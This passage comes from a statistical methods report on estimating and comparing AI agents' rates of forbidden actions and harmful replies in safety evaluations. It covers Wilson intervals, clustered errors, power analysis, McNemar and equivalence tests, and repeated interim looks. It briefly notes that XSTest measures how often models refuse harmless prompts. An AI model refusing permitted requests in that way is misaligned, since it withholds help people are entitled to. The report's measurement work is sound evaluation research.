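Researchers have tested these formulas on simulated AI evaluations, where they set the true rate themselves and can count how often each interval contains it. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results with 3 questions, and another 200 each with 10, 30 and 100 questions.

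With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results many times, also fell short of their stated coverage. Wilson intervals came close to theirs, as did Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible in advance. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these and consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary. Few of their simulated rates were close to zero, so Wald coverage for rare events is lower than 92.5%.

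A larger comparison accompanies evalstats, a free software package for analysing AI evaluations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates tests with 15 to 100 items and twelve true pass rates between 2% and 98%, drawing 2,000 samples for each combination. A second set of simulations draws small samples from real benchmark results and uses the full benchmark's average as the true value.

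| Method | Average coverage, simulated | Lowest coverage, simulated | Average width, simulated (percentage points) | Average coverage, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 | 90.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 | 95.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 | 97.5% |

The Wald intervals are the narrowest, but they are too narrow to contain the true rate as often as they should. Even with 100 items, their average coverage was 91.3%, against 94.6% for Wilson. Arawjo recommends Wilson, preferring it to Jeffreys because it is consistent with the package's other non-Bayesian methods, not because it performs better. The paper also advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items.

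Miller recommends the normal formula for language-model evaluations and regards bootstrapping as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. This advice is for tests with many questions. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. For 300 events in 1,000 trials, the normal (Wald) interval is 27.2% to 32.8% and the Wilson interval is 27.2% to 32.9%. The normal formula also extends easily to scores that aren't simply pass or fail, which the binomial intervals can't handle.

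The number of trials is a poor guide to whether the Wald interval is reliable. With 5 events in 10,000 trials, Wald gives an upper limit of 0.09% and Wilson gives 0.12%, because the normal curve approximates a count of 5 badly however many trials produced it. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a sample size above which the normal formula is always sound. Safety evaluators should look at the number of events instead, and since Wilson takes no extra effort to compute, they may as well use it throughout.

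### When trials are not independent

Model A's 200 attempts came from only 50 scenarios, and repeated runs of one scenario tend to give similar results. Every interval above is therefore too narrow for claims about scenarios in general.

*Clustered standard errors* correct for this by measuring how far results in the same group, or cluster, rise and fall together. In Miller's formula, $s_{i,c}$ is the score of run $i$ in cluster $c$ and $\bar s$ is the average score:

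$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

The sum covers every pair of runs within a cluster, which in the worked example is a scenario. A pair adds to the variance when both scores are above average or both are below, and subtracts from it when one is above and the other is below.

The ordinary standard error of Model A's rate is 0.86 percentage points. The clustered standard error would be 0.84 points if its 3 events came from three different scenarios, and 1.48 points if all 3 came from one scenario. The variance is about three times as large in the second case, even though the numbers of events and trials are the same.

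On real benchmarks the correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In Miller's calculations for Anthropic's models, its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

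The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters:

$$\rho = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}}}.$$

When $\rho$ is 0, knowing which scenario a run came from doesn't help predict its result, and when $\rho$ is 1, all runs of a scenario give the same result. If a behaviour has an overall rate of $p$ and occurs in one run, the chance that it occurs in another run of the same scenario is $p + \rho(1-p)$. With a rate of 1.5% and a $\rho$ of 0.3, that chance is 31%.

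The *design effect* follows from $\rho$ and the number of runs per scenario, $m$. If each result has variance $v$, the total for one scenario has a variance of $mv$ from the individual runs. The $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of runs add $\rho v$ each. Together these make $mv[1+(m-1)\rho]$, compared with $mv$ for independent runs. So

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 4 runs per scenario and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is 1.9. Model A's 200 trials then give as much information as about 105 independent trials, so their *effective sample size* is about 105. Using 105 trials and the observed rate of 1.5% in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 0.5%–4.3% to 0.4%–6.1%.

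Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested this kind of adjustment on simulated texts by many people, where each person's texts formed a cluster. The average accuracy was 90% and $\rho$ was about 0.1. Even after the adjustment, Wald intervals contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time. Wilson intervals came close to 95% coverage if they also allowed for the small number of clusters.

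This further correction multiplies the effective sample size by $(1.96/t)^2$, where $t$ comes from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. This distribution has wider tails than the normal curve. For 50 scenarios, $t$ is 2.01, which lowers the effective sample size from 105 to 100 and raises Model A's upper limit slightly, to 6.2%. The correction is larger with fewer clusters. Anglin's simulations did not include behaviours as rare as 1%, so the adjusted interval is an approximation at such rates.

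Evaluators also need a value for $\rho$, which Model A's results can't supply. Three events in three scenarios would suggest a $\rho$ of about zero, and three in one scenario about 0.66. Model B's results contain no information about $\rho$, and its clustered standard error is zero. The value has to come from a pilot study, similar tests or an assumption in the study plan. Miller's MGSM figures imply a $\rho$ of about 0.28, but that value is for correct answers to translated questions, not forbidden actions by agents. It is safer to report intervals for two or three plausible values of $\rho$.

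Model B's rate has an upper bound that holds for any $\rho$. Four runs of a scenario are at least as likely as one run to contain an event, so the chance that a scenario has no event in any of its four runs is at most $1-p$. The chance that 50 independent scenarios all have none is then at most $(1-p)^{50}$, and setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of 5.8%. With an effective sample size of 105, the approximate bound is 2.8%. The rule of three applied to all 200 runs gives 1.5%, which is correct only if repeated runs are as informative as new scenarios.

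Sometimes the right cluster is larger than a scenario. If the 50 scenarios were variations on ten templates, results could also be alike within a template, and evaluators should treat each template as a cluster.

### Reusing the same scenarios

The worked study uses 50 new scenarios each month, with 4 runs of each, so after five looks every model has 1,000 trials from 250 scenarios. The design effect is still 1.9, so the effective sample size is about 526.

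Suppose the evaluators had instead reused the first 50 scenarios every month. Each scenario would have 20 runs by the end, and the design effect would be $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$. The 1,000 trials would give about as much information as 149 independent ones, not much more than the 105 after the first month. No matter how many runs they added, the effective sample size could not exceed $50/0.3$, or about 167.

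If 15 of the 1,000 trials contained events, the adjusted Wilson interval would be 0.8% to 2.9% with new scenarios and 0.4% to 5.0% with reused ones. This comparison applies to claims about scenarios in general. The extra runs are much more informative if evaluators only want to know how the model behaves in those particular 50 scenarios.

### A fixed test or similar situations

That distinction is central to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3). It calls performance on the fixed set *benchmark accuracy* and performance on similar questions in general *generalized accuracy*. The same distinction applies to the rate of a forbidden action.

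The variance formula for repeated runs near the start of the report applies to similar scenarios. For a fixed set of $n$ scenarios with $K$ runs each, differences between scenarios no longer add uncertainty, and the variance is only

$$\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{nK}.$$

The standard error of Model A's 1.5% rate, with a $\rho$ of 0.3, is 0.72 percentage points if the rate describes only the 50 scenarios in the test and 1.18 points if it describes scenarios like them in general. The formula for 200 independent trials gives 0.86 points, which is too large for the first case and too small for the second.

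Many evaluators run each question once, then divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. NIST explains that this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider set of questions) but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the fixed benchmark). Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Both results are correct, but a headline calling one model "significantly better" omits which kind of accuracy the evaluators tested.

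Even an interval for similar scenarios depends on how the evaluators chose the scenarios. If they wrote all 50 around office work, the interval covers only other office scenarios that the same process might have produced. No statistical adjustment can extend it to scenarios where an agent controls laboratory equipment.

Keller and colleagues also recommend *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate a language model's overall ability and the difficulty of each question together. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that this approach could estimate generalized accuracy with less uncertainty than simple averages. The approach requires more assumptions, such as a particular shape for the distribution of question difficulty, though evaluators can partly check these against the data.

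The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, a set of models scored about 83% on both reading small tables and judging logical arguments. On the table task, their answers to each question were more consistent from run to run, but their success varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore help less on the table task than on the logic task.

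### Hierarchical models for small samples

Running an agent can cost hundreds of dollars per task, so some evaluations have very few trials. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for such evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points. The framework uses *hierarchical models*, which explicitly represent the levels in the data: runs within scenarios, scenarios within topics, and topics within a whole test.

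A simple version for the worked example gives each scenario $i$ its own event probability $p_i$:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\beta$ sets the overall level, $u_i$ is how much more or less tempting scenario $i$ is than usual, and $\sigma$ is how much scenarios vary. The logarithm keeps every probability between 0 and 1. Evaluators choose priors for $\beta$ and $\sigma$, and the software works out which values fit both the priors and the data.

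The main benefit is *partial pooling*, which means each scenario's estimate also uses data from the other scenarios. Suppose one scenario had an event in 1 of its 4 runs. Its own rate of 25% is unreliable because it comes from so few runs, but using the overall rate of 1.5% would ignore the event. A standard approximation takes a weighted average of the two rates, with a weight of $m\rho/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ on the scenario's own rate. With 4 runs and a $\rho$ of 0.3, that weight is 63% and the estimate is about 16%.

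Luettgau and colleagues argue that conventional methods such as t-tests depend on large samples and handle nested data poorly. They also criticise judging safety by comparing a single score with a threshold, since a score of 24.9% is hardly safer than one of 25.1%. A Bayesian model can instead give the probability that the rate is above the threshold, given the data and the priors.

The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues provide some support for this approach. With clustered questions, the clustered normal formula's coverage was too low in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size. That model had an advantage because its assumptions nearly matched the process that generated the data, but it also did well when the true rates followed a different distribution from its prior. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian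 alternative for clustered data, but the adjusted Wilson interval that Anglin tested is one, and it is much simpler than the Bayesian model.

With 3 events in 50 scenarios, the data provide little information about $\sigma$, so the prior largely determines a hierarchical model's result. Evaluators should therefore repeat the analysis with several reasonable priors and report how much the interval changes. Hierarchical models are most useful when they can pool information across related results, such as those from six AI models tested on the same scenarios or from several related tests. For a single AI model with only a few events, the adjusted Wilson interval is easier to explain and check.

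### How much more runs can help

Repeated runs reduce *answer noise*, the variation in a model's results on the same question, but not *question noise*, the variation from the choice of test questions. With the worked example's assumed $\rho$ of 0.3, running each scenario twice instead of once reduces the variance by 35%, and running it four times reduces it by 53%. The reduction can't exceed 70%, however many times each scenario is run.

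Wang measured both kinds of noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models were compared on the same questions, answer noise was usually larger than question noise, because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half that from answer noise. Averaging over repeated runs can therefore make such comparisons much more sensitive.

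That finding does not carry over to the rate of a single model, because there is no second model to cancel out the variation between problems. Wang illustrates the contrast with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and a model that solves about half of them. If evaluators compare two models without matching their answers by problem, averaging over repeated runs lowers the standard error of the difference from about 6 to 4 percentage points. If they match the answers, averaging lowers it from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

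Evaluators sometimes run a whole test several times and use the spread of the scores as their error bar. That spread measures only how much the model's answers vary between runs. A model that always gave the same answers would have an error bar of zero, even if the test had very few questions.

Lowering the temperature setting to make answers less random is not a good substitute for repeated runs. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. If the model always gave its more likely answer, it would get the same half of the questions right on every run. The answer noise would disappear, but the variance between questions would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance would be the same as for a single run at the normal temperature, and averaging over more runs could no longer reduce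 it. Changing the temperature can also change the average score, so the result may not describe the model as people use it.

These studies mostly concern accuracy on question sets, and the balance between new scenarios and repeat runs could be different for rare forbidden actions. For a model with no events, adding new scenarios is the safer choice. Ten more runs of each of Model B's 50 scenarios, all without an event, would leave the bound that holds for any $\rho$ at 5.8%. Fifty new scenarios without an event would lower it to 3.0%, and covering the full set of 250 without an event would lower it to 1.2%.

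## Planning how many trials are needed

After the first month, Model A had 3 events and Model B had none, and the evaluators could not tell whether the models differed. They could have predicted this before running any trials, because 200 trials per model can reliably detect only very large differences. A *power analysis* shows how large a difference must be to be detected reliably, and evaluators should do one while they can still change the design.

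### What to settle before calculating

Planning starts with the decision the study is meant to inform. Suppose a customer already uses Model B and will switch to Model A unless Model A takes the forbidden action clearly more often than Model B does. The study then has to compare two rates, which takes more trials than estimating an upper limit for one.

The evaluators next need a guess at Model B's rate, the *baseline*, from a pilot study or earlier tests. With 1,000 independent trials per model, a study can reliably detect a rise of 1.7 percentage points from a baseline of 1%, but only a rise of at least 3.1 points from a baseline of 5%. If the guess is poor, it is worth repeating the calculation for several baselines.

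The smallest difference that matters should be chosen by its consequences. If the agent will do 10,000 tasks a month, a rise in the rate of forbidden actions from 1% to 2% means 100 more of them every month, and the customer has to decide whether that is tolerable. The customer can't decide this from the budget or from the differences found in earlier studies.

The usual targets are a 5% chance of a false positive and 80% power. With 80% power, one in five studies will miss a real difference of the chosen size. Missing a dangerous model may do more harm than a false alarm. Raising the power to 90% halves the chance of missing such a difference but takes about a third more trials.

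The last input is the dependence between trials. The worked example runs each scenario four times, with an assumed design effect of 1.9, so it needs 1.9 times as many trials as it would if they were independent.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether rewording a safety policy changes the verdicts of models that act as graders. They decided in advance that a change in 5% of verdicts would matter, and chose 300 test items, which gave more than 85% power to detect a change of that size. For a second dataset, meant to replicate the first result, they used 200 items and accepted 80% power to detect a change in 7% of verdicts.

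### From a difference to a number of trials

A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of studies, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Writing out the standard error for two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and solving for the number of trials per model gives

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \times \text{design effect}.$$

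To detect a doubling from 1% to 2%, the evaluators would need about 2,320 independent trials per model, or about 4,400 with a design effect of 1.9. The worked study has only 1,000, which gives it about 45% power to detect a doubling if the trials are independent and 27% if the design effect is 1.9.

When the budget fixes the number of trials, evaluators can solve the same equation for $p_2$. The gap between $p_2$ and the baseline is then the *minimum detectable effect*. For a baseline of 1%, the other model's rate has to be at least this high for 80% power:

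| Trials per model | Independent trials | Design effect of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (the first look) | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| 1,000 (the full study) | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 5,000 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Even the full study can therefore miss a model that breaks the rule three times as often as the baseline. If that isn't good enough, the evaluators can write more scenarios, or use more scenarios and run each one fewer times. They can also tell the customer beforehand that the study will detect only larger differences.

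The numbers in the table are for scored trials. Model A lost 6% of its attempts to infrastructure failures in the first month, and at that rate the evaluators would have to launch about 1,064 attempts to score 1,000. The table also assumes a single comparison at the end. Interim looks and comparisons among six models both require more trials.

### When events are too few for the formula

The formula uses a bell-curve approximation, which can be badly wrong when events are rare. Suppose Model A's true rate is 1%, Model B's is zero, and each has 200 independent trials. The formula gives a 29% chance of detecting the difference, but an exact calculation gives 1.6%.

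The exact figure uses *Fisher's exact test*, which takes the total number of events as given and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both models have the same event rate. This probability is the *p-value*, and a value below 0.05 counts as a significant difference. When one model has no events, the other needs at least 6 in 200 trials for a significant difference, since 5 against 0 gives a p-value of 0.06. A model with a 1% event rate has 6 or more events in only 1.6% of 200-trial studies.

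The same method can check the 2.7% and 3.6% in the table. It adds up the binomial probabilities of all the pairs of event counts that would give a significant result. With 1,000 independent trials per model and true rates of 1% and 2.7%, Fisher's test has 78% power. The chi-squared test, which uses the normal approximation, has 83% power, but its false-positive rate is slightly above 5%. In the clustered case, with an effective sample size of 526 and true rates of 1% and 3.6%, Fisher's test has 77% power and the chi-squared test has 83%. The formula's answers are therefore about right for this study, though evaluators who plan to use Fisher's test should raise them to 2.8% and 3.7%.

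Treating clustered trials as a smaller number of independent ones is itself an approximation. A simulation avoids it:

1. Give each of the 250 scenarios its own event probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $p(1/\rho-1)$ and $(1-p)(1/\rho-1)$. Here $p$ is the model's overall rate and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation.
2. Draw four runs of each scenario from that probability, and do the same for the other model.
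3. Apply the test that the study will really use, including its adjustment for clustering.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the test declares a difference.

The result is the study's power. Setting both models to the same rate gives the false-positive rate instead. This is worth checking because a test that exceeds its 5% limit will also appear to have more power. A simulation can also include lost attempts and unequal numbers of runs, which the formula leaves out.

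### Comparing models on the same scenarios

The calculations so far have treated the two models' results as separate samples. But in the worked study, every model runs on the same scenarios, and a scenario that tempts one is likely to tempt others. A *paired* comparison measures the difference between the models within each scenario, so variation that affects both models equally cancels out.

When two models each run every scenario once, each scenario has four possible outcomes: an event for both models, for neither, for the first only, or for the second only. *McNemar's test* uses only the numbers of scenarios with the last two outcomes, $b$ and $c$. If the models have equal event rates, each of these $b+c$ disagreements is equally likely to go either way. The test therefore calculates the probability that $b+c$ fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as $b$ and $c$.

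Suppose two models each run the same 1,000 scenarios once, and one has 20 events while the other has 10. If no scenario has an event for both models, the scenarios where they disagree split 20 to 10 and the p-value is 0.10. If 8 scenarios have an event for both models, the split is 12 to 2 and the p-value is 0.013. Each model's event rate is the same in both cases, but the evidence of a difference between the models is much stronger in the second.

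For planning, the paired formula is

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{d-(p_1-p_2)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $d$ is the share of scenarios on which the models disagree. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use McNemar's test to check whether a version of a model that is cheaper to run has lost accuracy. With accuracy near 50% and disagreement on about 10% of questions, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. An unpaired study would then need about five times as many questions.

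Most pairs of models are less alike than a model and its cheaper copy. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons among five small open models. In every one, the paired test needed fewer questions than the unpaired test, by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4, with a median of 2.15. In Miller's planning example, 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models whose scores correlate at 0.5. Without pairing, about 1,450 are needed.

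Repeated runs can make still smaller differences detectable. Miller shows that with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one could cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. In Wang's HumanEval example, combining pairing with averaging over repeated runs lowers the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Pairing saves fewer scenarios when events are rare. With event rates of 1% and 2.7%, it saves the most if every scenario that triggers the event in the safer model also triggers it in the other, which reduces the number needed from about 980 to about 460. If the models' events are unrelated, pairing saves nothing. Evaluators who have no pilot data on the overlap should plan with the unpaired figure.

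McNemar's test doesn't suit a design with four runs of each scenario, because pairing Model A's first run with Model B's first run is arbitrary and the 1,000 resulting pairs would not be independent. The evaluators should instead calculate one difference per scenario, Model A's share of runs with an event minus Model B's, and analyse the 250 differences. A simple test randomly swaps the two models' labels within scenarios many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large, in either direction, as the observed one. In the first month, this test would give a p-value of 0.25 if Model A's 3 events came from three scenarios, and a p-value of 1, or no evidence of a difference, if they all came from one.

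Paired differences can still cluster in larger groups, such as topics. Kotawala compared the fourth- and fifth-ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 14 subject areas. The comparison needed 432 questions under the basic formula. Adjusting for clustering raised this to 13,621, more than the test contains, because the gap between the two models came mostly from a few subjects.

Evaluators who use an off-the-shelf calculator should check what its answer means. In Kotawala's example, comparing accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3 requires 1,028 shared questions. It seems natural to adjust a calculator's answer by multiplying it by one minus the correlation, but for three of the five tools and formulas examined, this gives 515, about half the number needed.

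### How well can current safety tests compare models?

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the power of eight widely used sets of safety test prompts to detect a halving of the harm rate, from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. These figures are for a one-sided test, which can detect only a fall in the rate. In a two-sided test, SafetyBench's power would be about 47%. Kaur finds that 80% power would require about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test, or 4,670 in a two-sided one.

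The audit assesses only the size of the test sets. Kaur assumes a 1% harm rate for all eight, although they measure different things. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, for instance, measure how often a model refuses when it shouldn't. The suites have much more power when harms are common. At an assumed rate of 8%, half of them have enough power to detect a halving of that rate.

Kaur distinguishes comparing two models from putting an upper bound on one model's rate of harmful replies. A set that is too small for the comparison may still be large enough for the bound. A run of 299 prompts without a harmful reply is enough to bound the rate below 1%, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large. This is a strength of the existing tests, but a study meant to show that a model's rate is below the limit also needs a good chance of succeeding when the rate really is that low. A model with a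 true rate of 0.5% would give no harmful replies to 299 prompts only 22% of the time. To have about an 80% chance of showing that such a model's rate is below 1%, evaluators would need about 2,000 prompts and would have to allow up to 12 harmful replies. That is still far fewer than the 3,679 prompts per model needed to compare two models.

The power figures also assume independent prompts, but many of these sets contain groups of prompts written from the same template. Kaur describes this problem but doesn't adjust the headline numbers for it. With groups of ten similar prompts and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The number of prompts needed for a two-sided test then rises from 4,670 to about 8,900, and SafetyBench's power in a one-sided test falls from 59% to about 39%.

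Pairing, by contrast, reduces the number of prompts needed. Kaur treats the two models' results as separate samples, but evaluators normally give both models the same prompts. If the other model fails on every prompt where the safer model fails, about 1,600 prompts would be enough for a two-sided test. The true requirement probably lies between the extremes. Five of the eight sets would be expected to fall short of even the lowest figure if they are similar in size to XSTest, HarmBench and AdvBench, which have 250 to 520 prompts.

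### Overlapping intervals

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap, and conclude that the rates are the same if they do. This is a mistake even when the intervals are correct. For separate samples, Miller's formula for the standard error of a difference is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2},$$

which is smaller than $SE_A+SE_B$. If the two standard errors are equal, the difference is significant once it reaches 2.77 of them, but the intervals keep overlapping until it reaches 3.92.

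The Wilson interval is 0.5% to 1.8% for 10 events in 1,000 trials and 1.5% to 3.4% for 23 events in 1,000. These intervals overlap, yet Fisher's test comparing the two rates gives a p-value of about 0.03. Pairing the trials can further increase the discrepancy between checking for overlap and testing the difference directly.

Overlapping intervals do not show that two rates are equal, even if the difference is not significant. In the first month, the intervals for Models A and B overlapped, and a standard interval for the difference between their rates runs from −0.6 to +4.3 percentage points. The models could be equally safe, or Model A's rate could be four points higher. Evaluators should report the interval for the difference, since readers are trying to judge that difference when they compare the separate intervals.

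### A published comparison, reanalysed

A case from 2024 shows how much can depend on a test's size and its grader. Guan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than earlier leading models. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) checked whether the results on public test sets were enough to support this claim when o1 was compared with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimated the counts by measuring a published chart.

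| Test | Prompts | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (StrongREJECT), automated grader | 313 | 274 | 247 | 0.004 |
| Harmless requests (XSTest) | 250 | 232 | 222 | 0.12 |
| Harmful requests (StrongREJECT), human graders | 313 | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

Only the first difference was significant, and it disappeared when people did the grading. The automated grader had understated Claude's safety by about 11 percentage points and o1's by 4.5. More prompts would not have fixed this, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the grader's bias.

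The XSTest result is unsurprising for a test of that size. With 250 prompts per model and a baseline of 90%, an unpaired comparison has 80% power only if the other model scores about 96%. But Beyer and colleagues also used unpaired tests even though the models were given the same prompts. McNemar's test, which is paired, could give a p-value anywhere from 0.002 to about 0.18, depending on how far the two models' mistakes on XSTest overlapped. The public totals don't show that overlap, so calculating the p-value would require the result for each prompt. Beyer and colleagues stress that the overall finding about o1 remains well supported, because Guan and colleagues also used larger internal test sets.

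### Showing that nothing has changed

Developers often want to claim that a new version is as safe as the old one. A non-significant difference does not support that claim, because almost any two models would show no significant difference in a small enough study. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that evaluators have to set a *margin*, the largest difference they would still call "the same", before they see the data.

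An *equivalence test* then reverses the usual null hypothesis, so that the null is a difference at least as large as the margin. The common version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a rise that large and one to rule out a fall that large. Both must reject their null hypotheses, which happens exactly when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

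Suppose two models in the worked study each end with 10 events in 1,000 trials. If the trials are independent, the 90% interval for the difference in event rates is about −0.7 to +0.7 percentage points, which supports equivalence within 1 point but not within half a point. With a design effect of 1.9, the interval extends just over 1 point either way, so it no longer supports equivalence within 1 point, even though the observed rates are identical.

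A result can also show both a significant difference and equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models' scores on Korean and English puzzles. Four models had a significant gap between the languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the study's 10-point margin for differences too small to matter.

A margin therefore needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points to test whether eight models that it groups together are equivalent, because the gap between that group and another is 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. Margins like these would be too wide for a rare forbidden action. With a baseline of 1% and a margin of 5 points, a model that broke the rule five times as often would still count as equivalent.

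Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials needed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) applies a 2-point margin to a set of 1,037 law-school admission questions but not to an official test of 77 questions, because that test is too small. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, a smaller and cheaper version of an original, performs as well as the original, and found that none used a margin set in advance. Singh also compared 1,707 pairs of test results and found 145 in which both versions had exactly the same score, but in 128 of those the two versions had answered different questions correctly.

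Singh tabulates how many questions an equivalence claim needs, but the numbers are too low for the stated 80% power. The formula uses 0.84, the value for a single one-sided test. If the true difference is zero, an equivalence test can fail on either side, and the correct value is 1.28. Singh's sample sizes give about 60% power, and reaching 80% takes 1.39 times as many questions. For one comparison of two compression methods with a 2-point margin, the requirement rises from 2,730 questions to about 3,780.

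For two models with true rates of 1%, showing equivalence within 1 point takes about 1,700 independent trials per model, or 3,200 with a design effect of 1.9. A developer who only wants to show that a new version is not worse by more than 1 point can run a one-sided *non-inferiority* test, which takes about 1,220 trials per model, or 2,330 with the same design effect. This test usually fits a safety claim better, because the claim doesn't require ruling out that the new version is safer.

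### Power after the results are in

When a study finds no significant difference, people sometimes recalculate its power as if the observed difference were the true one. This *observed power* adds no information because it is just the p-value in another form. In the usual two-sided test, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, and a p-value of 0.25 gives about 21%. A non-significant result will therefore always appear to come from a study with low power, however large the study was. Kotawala avoids using observed power to judge whether a ranking is true. The useful figures are the power to detect a difference chosen in advance and the interval for the observed difference.

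Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. Suppose two models have true rates of 1% and 1.5%, and each has 1,000 independent trials. The true difference is 0.5 percentage points, but the observed difference must be at least about 1 point to be significant. About 17% of such studies would find a significant difference, and the average difference among them would be about 1.2 points, roughly two and a half times the true one. Evaluators who publish or act on only the significant results will consistently overestimate how much models differ.

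A larger study reduces this exaggeration because it can detect differences closer to the true size. When a small study produces a striking result, evaluators should repeat the comparison on new scenarios and estimate the difference from the new data alone.

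## How repeated looks raise the false-positive rate

The calculations in the previous section assume that the evaluators test for a difference once, at the end, but the worked study has five monthly looks. Suppose Models A and B have the same true rate, and the evaluators compare the running totals every month and announce a difference the first time the p-value falls below 0.05. Each test on its own has a 5% chance of a false positive. The *study-wide false-positive rate*, which is the chance that at least one of the five tests gives a false positive, is about 14%.

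### Where the extra errors come from

At the first look, each model has 200 trials and the chance of a false positive is 5%. At the second look, each has 400 trials, including the 200 from the first. That test also has a 5% chance of a false positive, but some studies that reach significance at the second look had already done so at the first, so the chance of a false positive in at least one of the two looks is less than 10%.

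The total false-positive rate for two looks is 8.3%, so only 1.7% of studies are significant at both. About two-thirds of first-month false positives would therefore no longer be significant if evaluators waited for the second month's results, but evaluators who stop after the first month don't see this.

The more data two looks share, the more correlated their results are. University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of course slides on clinical trials, gives the correlation between the test statistics after $s$ and $t$ trials as $\sqrt{s/t}$. In the worked study, it is 0.71 between the first and second looks, 0.89 between the fourth and fifth, and 0.45 between the first and fifth. Because consecutive looks become more correlated as the study goes on, each look raises the overall false-positive rate by less than the one before, but still raises it.

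Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the totals in 1969. This table gives them for a two-sided 5% test at equally spaced looks, alongside the totals for looks that share no data:

| Number of looks | Running totals | Separate data at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |
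| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | almost 100% |

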